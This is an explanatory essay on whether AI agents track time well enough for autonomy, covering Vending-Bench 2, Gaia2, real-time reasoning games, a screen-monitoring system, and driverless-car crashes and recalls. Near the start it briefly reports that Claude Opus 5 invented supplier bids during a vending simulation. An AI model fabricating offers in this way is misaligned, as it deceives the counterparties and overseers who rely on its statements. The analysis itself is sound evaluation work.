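*Vending-Bench 2* is harder than its predecessor. It runs for a simulated year and adds late or failed deliveries, dishonest suppliers and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra ranks first on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard with an average final balance of $15,515, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Andon Labs, which created both versions, estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's result.

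An agent that regularly failed when a delivery was late would be unlikely to average $15,515, so the leading models have probably overcome the worst of the 2025 failures. But a bank balance depends on pricing, negotiation and honesty as well as timing. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Opus 5 invented supplier bids during its run. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark that covers several sites, argues more generally that final outcomes reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

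### Projecting or reacting?

An agent reacts if it changes course after an event, and projects if it prepares beforehand. The failed deliveries of 2025 were partly due to poor projection, because the agents treated a forecast ("expected on Tuesday") as an observation ("here on Tuesday"). With better projection, the agents would have allowed for the goods arriving late and known what to check before acting.

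In the best Claude 3.5 Sonnet run, the agent came closer to real projection. It noted that it had 46 cans of Red Bull left and was selling six or seven a day, more on weekends, and it ordered another 60. The stock would have lasted about a week and deliveries took a few days, so the agent ordered before it ran short. But Backlund and Petersson found that in this run it tended to order new products when it could have refilled the machine from its own storage.

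STT-Arena mostly measures how agents react to changes. Nobody could expect an agent to foresee a sudden visa rule or a refrigeration failure. Some other changes are predictable, such as tickets expiring at midnight, and an agent that anticipated the expiry could book early. But for solvable tasks the program checks only the final state, so an agent that books at 23:50 because of the deadline gets the same credit as one that misses the deadline and finds another solution.

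In PM-Bench, projection could help an agent decide when to check a channel. A shipment is "in progress" before it is "complete", so an agent that sees the earlier status could estimate when to look again. Agents working alone rarely managed this, and none of their setups caught more than 12.5% of the shipment tasks. The benchmark gives no credit for other kinds of preparation, and it counts doing a task early as a wrong action.

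If the on-call engineer is busy with an outage at 17:55, the release agent could show projection by asking a second engineer to review the update before 18:00. A test of this would have to record what the agent did before 18:00 and compare it with a run without the outage.

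## Can agents keep up with events that happen while they are reasoning?

STT-Arena, PM-Bench and Vending-Bench are all turn-based, so an agent loses nothing by reasoning slowly. Extra reasoning helps on most tasks, but in real-time tests it can make an agent miss the moment to act.

### A phone whose clock keeps running

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a simulated smartphone with 12 apps, including email, a calendar and a taxi service. The phone's clock keeps running while the model generates text. The harness delivers new messages just before its next request to the model, so the agent can't learn of them while it is reasoning.

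Of the 800 main tasks, 160 test timing. In one, the user wants the agent to message the colleagues the user is meeting today to ask who will order the cab, and to order one itself if nobody has replied after three minutes. The scoring program accepts an action from 5 seconds before the expected time to 25 seconds after it, so the agent has to order the cab between 2 minutes 55 seconds and 3 minutes 25 seconds after sending the messages. Other tasks require repeated actions, such as deleting new emails every minute for four minutes, or a response to an event, such as buying a pair of shoes as soon as the right size is in stock.

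The results for GPT-5 at three reasoning settings went in opposite directions:

| GPT-5's reasoning setting | Timed tasks | Average over all kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 5.2% | 18.2% |
| Low | 2.3% | 34.6% |
| High | 0.0% | 42.1% |

GPT-5 at the high setting had the best overall score of any model in the study, but it completed none of the timed tasks in three runs of each.

Froger and colleagues then repeated the timed tasks in an "instant" mode, where generating text takes no simulated time. The agent still has to wait three minutes before ordering the cab, but reasoning no longer delays it. GPT-5 at high reasoning rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, overtaking Claude 4 Sonnet, which rose from 8.1% to 26.7%.

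In this comparison, GPT-5 could work out what to do on about a third of the tasks but was too slow to do it in time. It failed the other two thirds even when its thinking time didn't count, so a faster copy of the same model would presumably fail them too.

Some of those remaining failures probably occurred because the tasks were hard in ways unrelated to timing. GPT-5 at high reasoning also failed 31% of the tasks that mainly require a long series of actions and 60% of those that require adapting to new information. The harness may also have contributed, because it allows only one tool call at a time and some timed tasks require several actions within a narrow window. A version that allowed several calls at once saved time and tokens but did not raise scores, although Froger and colleagues still consider parallel actions promising for such tasks.

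More reasoning did not slow every model down. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 8.5% on the timed tasks with extended thinking and 8.1% without it. With extended thinking, it wrote more at each step but needed fewer steps.

Nobody seems to have published scores on the timed tasks for models of 2026. In June 2026, Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* still had no entry later than September 2025, and its best timed score was Claude's 8.5%. The strongest models of late 2026 may do much better. *SCLATE* (2026), a platform for training and testing agents, reran 25 of the timed tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, mainly to check that a second simulator gave similar results. Both simulators delivered every event within two seconds of its scheduled time, so simulator delays can't explain why agents miss a 25-second window.

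### Reacting, planning, or both

Gaia2 has only two speeds, the model's own and infinitely fast. The Real-Time Reasoning Gym, the set of games in which Wen and colleagues count time in tokens, allows finer steps. Besides Snake, it includes Freeway, where the player crosses a road full of cars, and Overcooked, where the player cooks soup with a partner who follows a script. The researchers varied the difficulty of each game and the number of tokens an agent can write before the game moves on, from 32,000 down to 4,000.

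They compared a reactive agent with a planning agent. The reactive agent uses DeepSeek-V3, which answers without long reasoning, and chooses one move per step. The planning agent uses DeepSeek-R1, which reasons without a time limit, often over several steps of the game, and then produces a sequence of moves. By the time the plan is ready, the snake may have moved.

AgileThinker, the researchers' own design, runs both models in parallel:

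1. The planning model reasons continuously about the position it saw when it started.
2. Near the end of each step, the reactive model reads the current position and whatever the planning model has written so far, even if that is only half an argument.
3. The reactive model chooses the move, and the game advances.
4. The planning model carries on until its plan is complete, then starts again from a new position.

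In one game of Snake, the reactive agent, running alone, went for the nearest food and trapped itself three moves later. The planning agent recognized the trap but was still reasoning about an old position when the snake hit a wall. In AgileThinker, the reactive model read the planning model's warning in time and turned toward safer food.

The scores below are averages over the three games, where 1 is the best result observed.

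| Difficulty and tokens per step | Reactive | Planning | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Medium, 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Medium, 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Medium, 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Easy, 8,000 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.88 |
| Hard, 8,000 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.50 |

The planning agent's score fell from 0.92 to 0.05 as time pressure increased, while the reactive agent's fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games got harder. AgileThinker's score also fell in both cases, but much less.

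The agent that combines reacting and planning has its largest advantage at intermediate time budgets. At Snake, the planning agent beat it by 0.96 to 0.83 with 32,000 tokens per step, and the reactive agent beat it by 0.48 to 0.42 with 4,000. When a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.2, was tested on the hard versions of the games, the reactive agent won two of the three at 4,000 tokens per step. With so little time, the combined agent's second model can't reason far enough to help much.

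When AgileThinker's two models had to share a limited output speed, it still scored 0.72 on Freeway, 0.58 on Snake and 0.85 on Overcooked. These scores were well above either agent alone on Freeway and Overcooked, and somewhat above the reactive agent on Snake, so the extra computing that two models use probably doesn't explain all of the gain.

A final test measured time by the clock instead of in tokens, and AgileThinker again came first in all three games. Each step lasted six minutes because DeepSeek's service took that long to produce about 8,000 tokens. Even with that much time, the planning agent scored 0.12 on Freeway and zero on Overcooked.

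### Training with the clock running

With AgileThinker, someone has to decide in advance how much of each step goes to reacting. The best amount was about 5,000 tokens in Freeway and 2,000 in the other two games. Schneider and colleagues instead trained a single small model, Qwen3-4B, to decide for itself when to stop thinking and move. It learned by trial and error in Frogger and Snake.

They changed ordinary training in three ways. The game kept running during practice, new observations entered the model's text while it was still reasoning, and the time pressure rose gradually. Practice began with 1,600 tokens between updates, an interval that shrank every 40 training steps:

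`Δₙ = 1,600 × ρ^⌊n/40⌋`

Here n is the training step, the brackets mean rounding down, and ρ is a constant set so that the interval reaches its target at step 640. For a target of 50 tokens, ρ is about 0.805, so the interval shrinks by roughly a fifth each time. Halfway through training, it is about 283 tokens.

The table shows what each change added in Snake. The baseline is the same model trained in a game that waits. A score of 1 means the model collected everything it was supposed to.

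| Training | Trained tasks: 200 tokens | 100 | 50 | Held-out task: 200 tokens | 100 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The game waits | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| + The game keeps running | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| + Observations during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| + Gradually rising pressure | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

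At the highest pressure, the full method raised the score from 0.02 to 0.85 on trained tasks and from 0.01 to 0.60 on the held-out one. Most of the held-out gain came from practicing while the game kept running. Gradually raising the pressure added 25 points on the trained tasks at 50 tokens but only 3 on the held-out task, so at that speed the model seems to have learned something specific to the tasks it practiced. The researchers added the changes in only one order, and a different order might change how much of the gain is attributed to each.

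In the Snake training tasks, the model ate food while avoiding boulders, ate boulders while avoiding apples, and collected the safe ones among several lettered objects. The held-out task was also Snake, but the model had to eat five numbered items in ascending order. In Frogger, the held-out task was to cross the road and come back. The boards, the moves and the way time advances stayed much the same, so a score of 0.60 is evidence of transfer to a new goal in a familiar game. It doesn't show how the model would do in a new game, let alone in a team's message channel.

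In the held-out Frogger task, with 50 tokens between updates, the model trained in a waiting game lost every time because a car hit it before it acted. A version with a fixed limit on its reasoning always acted in time but won 24% of games, losing the rest by choosing a fatal move. The fully trained model won 69%, was too slow in 19% and chose badly in 12%. With 400 tokens between updates, the fixed-limit version won 97% of games and the fully trained model won 95%, so a simple cap on reasoning may be enough when time pressure is mild.

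Schneider and colleagues also tested AgileThinker, which averaged only 18% of the available reward on the held-out tasks. Their test was harsher than the original. They used a much smaller model and allowed at most 400 tokens per step, while Wen and colleagues allowed at least 4,000, so the two results don't contradict each other.

Raising the pressure gradually also requires an environment that the trainer can slow down, which is possible in a simulator but, as the researchers point out, not in the physical world. A company could build a simulated message channel for its release agent, but the training's usefulness would depend on how closely the simulated traffic resembled the real traffic.

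### Watching the screen between screenshots

A computer-use agent operates ordinary software by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. It usually takes a screenshot, reasons, acts, waits for a fixed time and takes another screenshot, seeing nothing in between. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one behind the appointment study, defines two errors that these gaps cause.

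An action is stale if it was valid on the screen the agent saw but is no longer valid on the screen where it lands. If v is 1 for a valid action and 0 for an invalid one, a stale action has:

`v(action, screen seen) = 1 and v(action, screen at the click) = 0`

An observation is premature if the agent takes its next screenshot before its last action has taken full effect, for example while a page is still loading. Waiting longer avoids this but wastes time, and no fixed wait suits every action. In the researchers' recordings, half of all screen changes settled within 1.2 seconds, but one in a hundred took more than 15.8 seconds.

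The NightWatch system leaves the agent unchanged and adds a second, very small model that monitors the screen continuously at ten frames a second. This model answers a fixed set of 16 questions, such as whether an error message has appeared or whether the button the agent is about to click is still there. Based on the answers, simple rules interrupt the agent's reasoning, cancel an outdated action, or wake the agent as soon as the screen is ready.

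In a whack-a-mole game, the agent saw a mole in the center hole and took almost five seconds to produce a click. The mole had moved by then, so NightWatch canceled the click and showed the agent the new screen. The agent's next click scored a point. The agent solved this game in all three runs with NightWatch and in none without it.

The researchers ran 100 tasks from OSWorld-Verified, a set of mostly static desktop tasks, and 49 from DynaCU-Bench, where pages change on their own. These are the results for the larger of two agents, which used the model MiMo-V2.6-Flash:

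| Measure | Usual loop | With NightWatch |
|---|---|---|
| Stale actions, OSWorld | 17.4% | 8.3% |
| Premature observations, OSWorld | 9.6% | 2.6% |
| Time per task outside reasoning, OSWorld | 197 s | 133 s |
| Total time per task, OSWorld | 666 s | 615 s |
| Success, OSWorld | 66.3% | 68.0% |
| Success, DynaCU-Bench | 39.5% | 44.2% |

NightWatch clearly saves time, but it is less certain that it makes agents more successful. The gain of 4.7 points on DynaCU-Bench amounts to two or three tasks, and scores varied by about as much between runs. The smaller agent, which used Qwen3.8-27B, scored 34.7% on that benchmark with and without NightWatch. Removing only the interruptions gave a score of 30.6%, below the 33.3% for a plain fixed wait in the same software, so differences of a few points may well be due to chance.

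The figures for stale actions also overstate the problem. The logs didn't show whether an action was still valid when it landed, so the researchers counted it as stale if anything significant on the screen had changed by then. When they counted only changes at the spot the agent was aiming for, the share of stale actions on OSWorld was 1.2% for the usual loop and 0.8% with NightWatch. This may be why halving the share under the broader count barely changed the success rate.

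The difficult part is deciding which changes matter. An existing method, PUSV, compares the pixels just before each click and blocks the click if they differ too much. It scored 33.3% on DynaCU-Bench, below the usual loop, and did especially badly on live dashboards, where a harmless refresh looks the same as an important change. A release agent that stopped for every new post in a busy channel would have the same problem and might never release anything.

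### Would faster hardware solve the problem?

Faster chips might be all that agents need to keep up. In the Real-Time Reasoning Gym, the planning agent scored 0.05 with 4,000 tokens per step and 0.92 with 32,000, which is the budget it would have if the model wrote eight times as fast. On DynaCU-Bench, the MiMo agent failed 21 tasks in every run, with and without NightWatch. It ran out of time in 53 of the 63 NightWatch runs on these tasks, often because the screen changed faster than it could respond. Interrupting the agent's reasoning doesn't help if the next screen will also be out of date before it can respond.

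Agents can also have timing failures that aren't caused by slowness. *One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) distinguishes four that can occur with the same response time. The table adds a fifth, premature observations. The paper's definition of "stale" is narrower than NightWatch's because it covers only cases where newer information was available before the agent committed to its action.

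| Failure | Example | What a faster model would change |
|---|---|---|
| Late | A notification disappears before the click arrives. | It could remove the failure. |
| Missed | A warning appears and vanishes between two screenshots. | It would help, because the agent would look more often. |
| Stale | A balloon's new position is available, but the agent clicks on the old one. | It would shrink the error without removing the cause. |
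| Invalidated | A click is right when the agent commits to it and wrong when it arrives. | It would change little, because the delay is in delivery. |
| Premature | The agent reads a page that is still loading. | It would change nothing, because the page sets the pace. |

Chen and Wang tested whether an agent based on Qwen3.8-27B could click on a moving balloon. At the higher speeds, it always missed. When the software moved the pending click to the balloon's latest position, it always hit. The model took just as long in both cases, so the misses could be fixed without making it faster. Their controller also cut the typical response time by 85.5% compared with an existing agent. With an eight-second deadline, that raised success from 0% to 100%, so speed and fresher information both matter.

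Some failures remain without time pressure. *GPTNT* (Parekh, McCallum and colleagues, 2026) used a video game in which one player sees a bomb, the other has the manual, and the two must talk to defuse it. None of the models tested defused even an entry-level bomb in real time, though nine out of ten pairs of people can. The models still struggled when the bomb had only one puzzle and they had unlimited time to think. They misread the screen, lost track of what had changed and rarely recovered from mistakes.

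An agent that hands work to other agents also has to reconcile their results, and its own speed can't remove that problem. *Async-RBench* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of work, includes cases where an old result arrives after a newer one, where two valid results support different conclusions, and where the same result arrives twice. An agent that always trusts the latest message would overwrite the newer result with the older one, however fast it is.

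It's also unclear whether developers would use faster hardware to speed up responses. If a chip is ten times as fast but the model writes ten times as much, the answer arrives no earlier. Developers have a reason to choose longer reasoning, since it more than doubled GPT-5's overall score on Gaia2, even though the model's score on timed tasks fell to zero.

Making the release agent ten times faster would fix only one of the two earlier examples. With the timer, the agent would cancel the update in 2.5 seconds instead of 25, more than 17 seconds before the deadline. But when the agent issues the release command itself, the update would go out at 18:00:10, still two seconds before the engineer's warning.

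## What do driverless cars show about extending autonomy to new places?

Driverless cars react in a fraction of a second, much faster than the agents in the real-time tests, but they can still lose track of what is happening around them. Companies have extended the cars' autonomy place by place, and regulators have collected reports of what went wrong. That record helps with the second team's question about how well the release agent's good performance in one place predicts its performance in another.

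### The conditions a car is designed for

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. The term comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International. The conditions can include the weather, the area, the time of day and certain features of the road or traffic (BSI, *Operational design domain (ODD)*, 2023). One example in Standardland's *ODD* is a system for slow freeway traffic in fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction. Another is a vehicle that may drive only in a defined area, in daylight, at up to 25 mph.

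Under guidance from the University of York, developers should show that a vehicle drives safely within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to operate in. They should also show that it detects when it has left the ODD and then reaches a safe state, for example by stopping or handing control to a person. Developers who can't show that the vehicle is safe enough may have to narrow the ODD. A car therefore needs some temporal awareness to operate only within its ODD, because a change such as heavy rain can put it outside the ODD while it is still on the same street.

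Uber's test program in Tempe, Arizona, had limits of this kind. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software could drive only on routes that Uber had mapped in advance by having a person drive them with the sensors running. Uber also capped the speed at 45 mph and ruled out highways, heavy rain and snow, but allowed driving at night. The software enforced the route, while the human operator had to watch for conditions such as bad weather.

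Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, enters new cities in stages. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) describes a first phase in which people drive the cars to map the streets and specialists test them. A commercial service may follow. Waymo started service in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa earlier in 2026 and opened it to everyone on October 14, according to its *From the road* (2026).

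Companies also expand existing service areas. In late October, Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area within a week, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026). A company can also extend an operational design domain (ODD) without adding territory, by allowing driving on freeways or in worse weather. It can later withdraw that permission, as Waymo has had to do.

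### Tempe, 2018: a car that discarded its own observations

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. She was crossing from the car's left, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead. The table shows how the software classified her from then on and the path it predicted for her.

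| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
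| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its way |

Whenever the software changed its classification of the woman, it stopped using her earlier positions. A single position gives no speed or direction, so it treated her as stationary. When the classification stayed the same for a moment, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer right around her as a stationary object. She was walking to the right, so 0.3 seconds later the plan no longer worked.

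The car failed to follow events. It had been detecting her for more than four seconds, but its software kept treating her as if she had just appeared. Better memory alone might not have prevented the crash, however. The software did not assign pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing. It could predict such a crossing only from the movements of someone it consistently classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

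Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed and to treat crossing mid-block as a possible goal for pedestrians. When Uber simulated the crash with a later version, the software recognized the victim as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The simulation included both changes, so it doesn't show how much the discarded history mattered by itself.

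The car also reacted slowly by design. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard. It also limited braking to 7 m/s² and the rate at which braking could increase to 5 m/s³. At that rate, full braking takes 1.4 seconds to build up, longer than the 1.2 seconds that remained. The car was designed to give an alert and slow down gradually if it could not avoid a collision within these limits, and it hit her at 39 mph.

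Uber's setup also turned off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and slowed the car below 10 mph in the other three.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The investigators also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. A few months earlier, the company had cut the operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked the videos of operators at work.

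The operator had completed this route 73 times in self-driving mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. Yet the software could not interpret an event there, and familiarity with the route may have made the operator less watchful.

### San Francisco, 2023: why the car moved again

On October 2, 2023, a car with no operator inside, run by the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco. The engineering firm Exponent analyzed the crash in an appendix to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's investigation report. Cruise commissioned both reports and redacted parts of Exponent's.

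The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were crossing an intersection side by side. A woman walked across the road ahead of them against the pedestrian signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her into the Cruise car's path.

The Cruise car had been tracking both the Nissan and the woman. It had checked whether either would enter its path, but not whether they might hit each other. After the Nissan hit the woman, the car tracked her only intermittently. It detected something in its way and began braking a quarter of a second before hitting her at 18.6 mph.

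The software then had to determine what kind of collision had occurred. It located the impact using the woman's position as tracked just beforehand. The lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, could detect only her raised leg, and the tracked position was wrong. The software classified the collision as a side impact, although the woman had been in front of the car.

Cruise had programmed an emergency stop for a frontal collision and a milder response, stopping in the outermost lane, for this kind of side collision. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabeled the lane's edge, so the software didn't treat the location as a valid place to stop. The car stood still for less than a tenth of a second, then drove on and dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

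The car collected more evidence while it was moving, but its software never revised its explanation of the collision. A camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs, and the software briefly detected her legs but did not track them. The system that controls wheel spin also recorded her body resisting the car's movement. The software stopped the car only after one wheel's rotation no longer matched the others', which it treated as a loss of driving ability.

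*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) compares the car's behavior to forgetting that a pedestrian was nearby. This fairly describes what happened before the impact, but losing her classification as a pedestrian did not cause the car to move afterward. According to Exponent, the collision software treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible pedestrian. The car moved because it had her location wrong, relied on a mislabeled map and followed a rule to clear the road.

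The two analyses also disagree about whether the car could have avoided the first impact. Exponent doubts it, even if the car had reacted when the Nissan hit the woman. Koopman argues that an earlier response could have prevented the impact, and Exponent's own figures give some support to that view. Exponent estimates that the car had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before the impact, when the woman had just landed in the lane. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the impact, so a car that recognized the danger then would have had about two seconds before it needed to brake.

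Exponent and Koopman agree more closely about the car's second movement. Exponent says that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already moving by then. Koopman recommends that cars wait briefly for remote help after a collision, and suggests that criticism of stalled robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to move its cars so quickly.

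Koopman considers Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging arguably the main reason that the company had to stop operating. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators and other officials on October 3. Its representatives played or tried to play a full video but did not point out the dragging, and Quinn Emanuel found that connection problems probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing it clearly. California suspended Cruise's permits on October 24.

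Cruise said that its cars had driven more than five million miles before this without injuring a pedestrian. That was a real achievement, but over those miles, another vehicle had presumably rarely or never thrown a person into a Cruise car's path. A long record in one city is weak evidence of how the cars will handle events that rarely appear in it.

### Waymo's record as it expanded

Waymo's much longer record is more encouraging. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reported on 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board, enough to detect moderate to large differences in the rates of less severe collisions. Comparing the rates of serious collisions takes more miles because they are rarer.

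Later studies compared driverless cars with human benchmarks. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes two by Kusano and colleagues. Their 2024 study covered 7.1 million miles and counted Waymo's crashes using the reports that companies must file with the federal government. Waymo's rate of crashes with any reported injury was 80% lower than the human benchmark, and its rate of police-reported crashes was 55% lower.

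Their 2025 study extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Single-vehicle injury crashes also fell significantly. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead compares the mix of crash types across all the companies that file reports. This method can't measure how often anyone crashes, but its results are consistent with those of the 2025 study.

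Waymo's latest figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026. El Español reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury collisions with other vehicles, while human drivers would have had about 404. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95% less common.

The reduction in injury crashes is close to the 80% in the 2024 study, although the human benchmarks differ. Waymo seems to have kept its advantage while driving many more miles. These are the company's own figures, but they are based on crashes it has to report, and a gap this large would remain even if the benchmark were quite inaccurate.

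The figures are less informative about new places. They cover Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reports that Waymo was running a commercial service in 13 metropolitan areas by September 1, 2026, so the comparison leaves out most of them. It also pools the miles, so a bad first month in a new city would barely change the result.

### What the injury rate did not show

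In the US, companies file safety recalls with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). For a driverless fleet, a recall can mean a software update or a new restriction on where the cars drive. Waymo filed several between December 2025 and November 2026.

| Recall | Vehicles | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2,895 | Cars passed stopped school buses. |
| Spring 2026 | 3,791 | Cars could slow down for a flooded road without stopping. |
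| June 2026 | 3,871 | Cars entered freeway construction zones. |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes. |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars did not stay stopped for police hand signals. |

Waymo cars in Atlanta and Austin drove past school buses with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. Waymo had updated all the affected cars by November 17, 2025, and filed the recall on December 10, according to dpa-AFX's *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Effectiveness Of Waymo School Bus Recall* (2026). But most of the incidents known to NHTSA happened after the update. The agency opened an inquiry into the fix on November 6, 2026, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026). Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the NTSB is also investigating how the cars behave around school buses.

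Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions with the buses or anyone near them, so a car could break this rule repeatedly without affecting the injury rate. The same update also shows that a company can wrongly believe for most of a year that it has fixed a problem.

The flood recall followed an incident on April 20, 2026, when an empty car drove into a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit in San Antonio, one of Waymo's newer cities. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) explains that cars could detect the water and slow down but still fail to stop. Waymo tightened its weather and map restrictions the same day.

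The freeway problem appeared in cities where Waymo already had extensive experience. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports at least 13 incidents in the June recall, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that cars had driven past ramp closure signs. Waymo took its cars off freeways while it worked on the software.

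Waymo issued its November freeway recall after its cars entered closed lanes 11 times. Hale (2026) reports in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* that Waymo again had no final fix and kept its cars off freeways in the meantime. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that both November recalls covered the entire driverless fleet.

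In all of these cases, a temporary condition overrode a permanent one. A lane that is normally open is closed for construction, or a police officer's hand signal replaces the traffic light. A detailed map helps little with such changes and may even lead the car to take the wrong action. It is too early, though, to call all of these cases failures of temporal awareness. A car may pass a school bus because it didn't see the stop arm, misunderstood the rule or started again too soon, and NHTSA is still looking for the cause. In the flood case, the car detected the change but chose the wrong response.

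NHTSA is also investigating a January 2026 crash in Santa Monica, in which a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle. According to Motor1, Waymo says the car braked from 17 mph to less than 6 mph before contact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child harder. If that is right, the car reacted well in very little time, which is quite different from driving into a closed lane.

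### What carries over to software agents

The idea of an ODD applies well to agents. The release agent's team could specify that the agent may publish updates on its own only if the channel has fewer than ten posts an hour, the freeze lasts no more than four hours, and silence counts as consent. The harness could count the posts and hand control to a person when the channel gets busier. The third condition is harder to detect. A car can compare its position with a map, but somebody has to tell the agent what silence means on each team.

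One lesson from the Tempe crash is that an agent should keep the dated messages when its description of them changes, such as when its notes first call a message a question and later an objection. The memory system by Bei and colleagues already does roughly this by linking each intention to the original messages. The Cruise crash shows the danger of a fallback that runs automatically after a wrong diagnosis. A release agent might respond to an error by restoring the old version of a program, which is usually sensible but could corrupt data if half of the servers have already switched to a new format. When the agent can safely pause, it should check what has happened before attempting a repair.

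Human supervision has similar weaknesses in both fields. An engineer who has approved 73 good releases may read the next one less carefully, just as Uber's operator watched a television show on a route she knew. The team should check how closely people review the agent's work before relying on their approval as a safeguard.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. Driving to an address has a clear end, and lanes and traffic lights are much the same in San Diego as in Phoenix. Two software teams, however, may use different tools and give opposite meanings to the same message, so moving an agent to a new team can be a larger change than moving a car to a new city.

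Uber's car also sensed its surroundings continuously, whereas the release agent sees its channel only occasionally. The car's lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras together covered every direction, and its software had the information it needed but misinterpreted it. Better reasoning about observations might have helped in Tempe, but it would not help the release agent with an objection it never received.

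Waymo can compare its injury rate with that of human drivers because both can be measured per mile and an injury is a reasonably clear outcome. By contrast, few software teams know how often their engineers release an update despite an objection. They could find out from old release logs, but the result would apply only to that team's work, and counting releases would give a spelling correction the same weight as a change to the payment system.

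Driverless car companies must also report crashes to the federal government, while news of a botched software release usually stays inside the company. But required reports can omit important facts. Cruise didn't tell NHTSA that its car had dragged a pedestrian until its third report, a month after the crash.

One advantage of software agents over driverless cars is that a team can often copy its message channel and release system, replay an old incident at its original speed, and change one thing at a time. For example, it could replay a case where the agent missed an objection, with and without the agent's earlier notes, to tell whether the cause was a memory failure or a missing rule.

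## Would better temporal awareness justify giving an agent autonomy in a new context?

Replaying old incidents shows only how an agent would have handled problems a team has already had. The second team would also need a general reason to expect the release agent to cope with problems the team hasn't had yet, and the agent's skill with time might be such a reason.

### The argument in four steps

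The argument for relying on temporal awareness runs as follows:

1. Agents fail in new contexts partly because they misread how events unfold.
2. Temporal awareness is a general skill, so an agent that has it in one context will have it in others.
3. An agent with this skill will notice when something is going wrong, and will then stop or ask.
4. The agent therefore needs less testing in each new context before a team gives it autonomy.

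The argument is appealing because nobody can list everything that might go wrong on a new team, but many problems arise because something that was true no longer is. An agent that watches for such changes could catch a problem nobody warned it about. For example, at 17:59 it might read in a message that releases now need two approvals, and ask who the second approver is.

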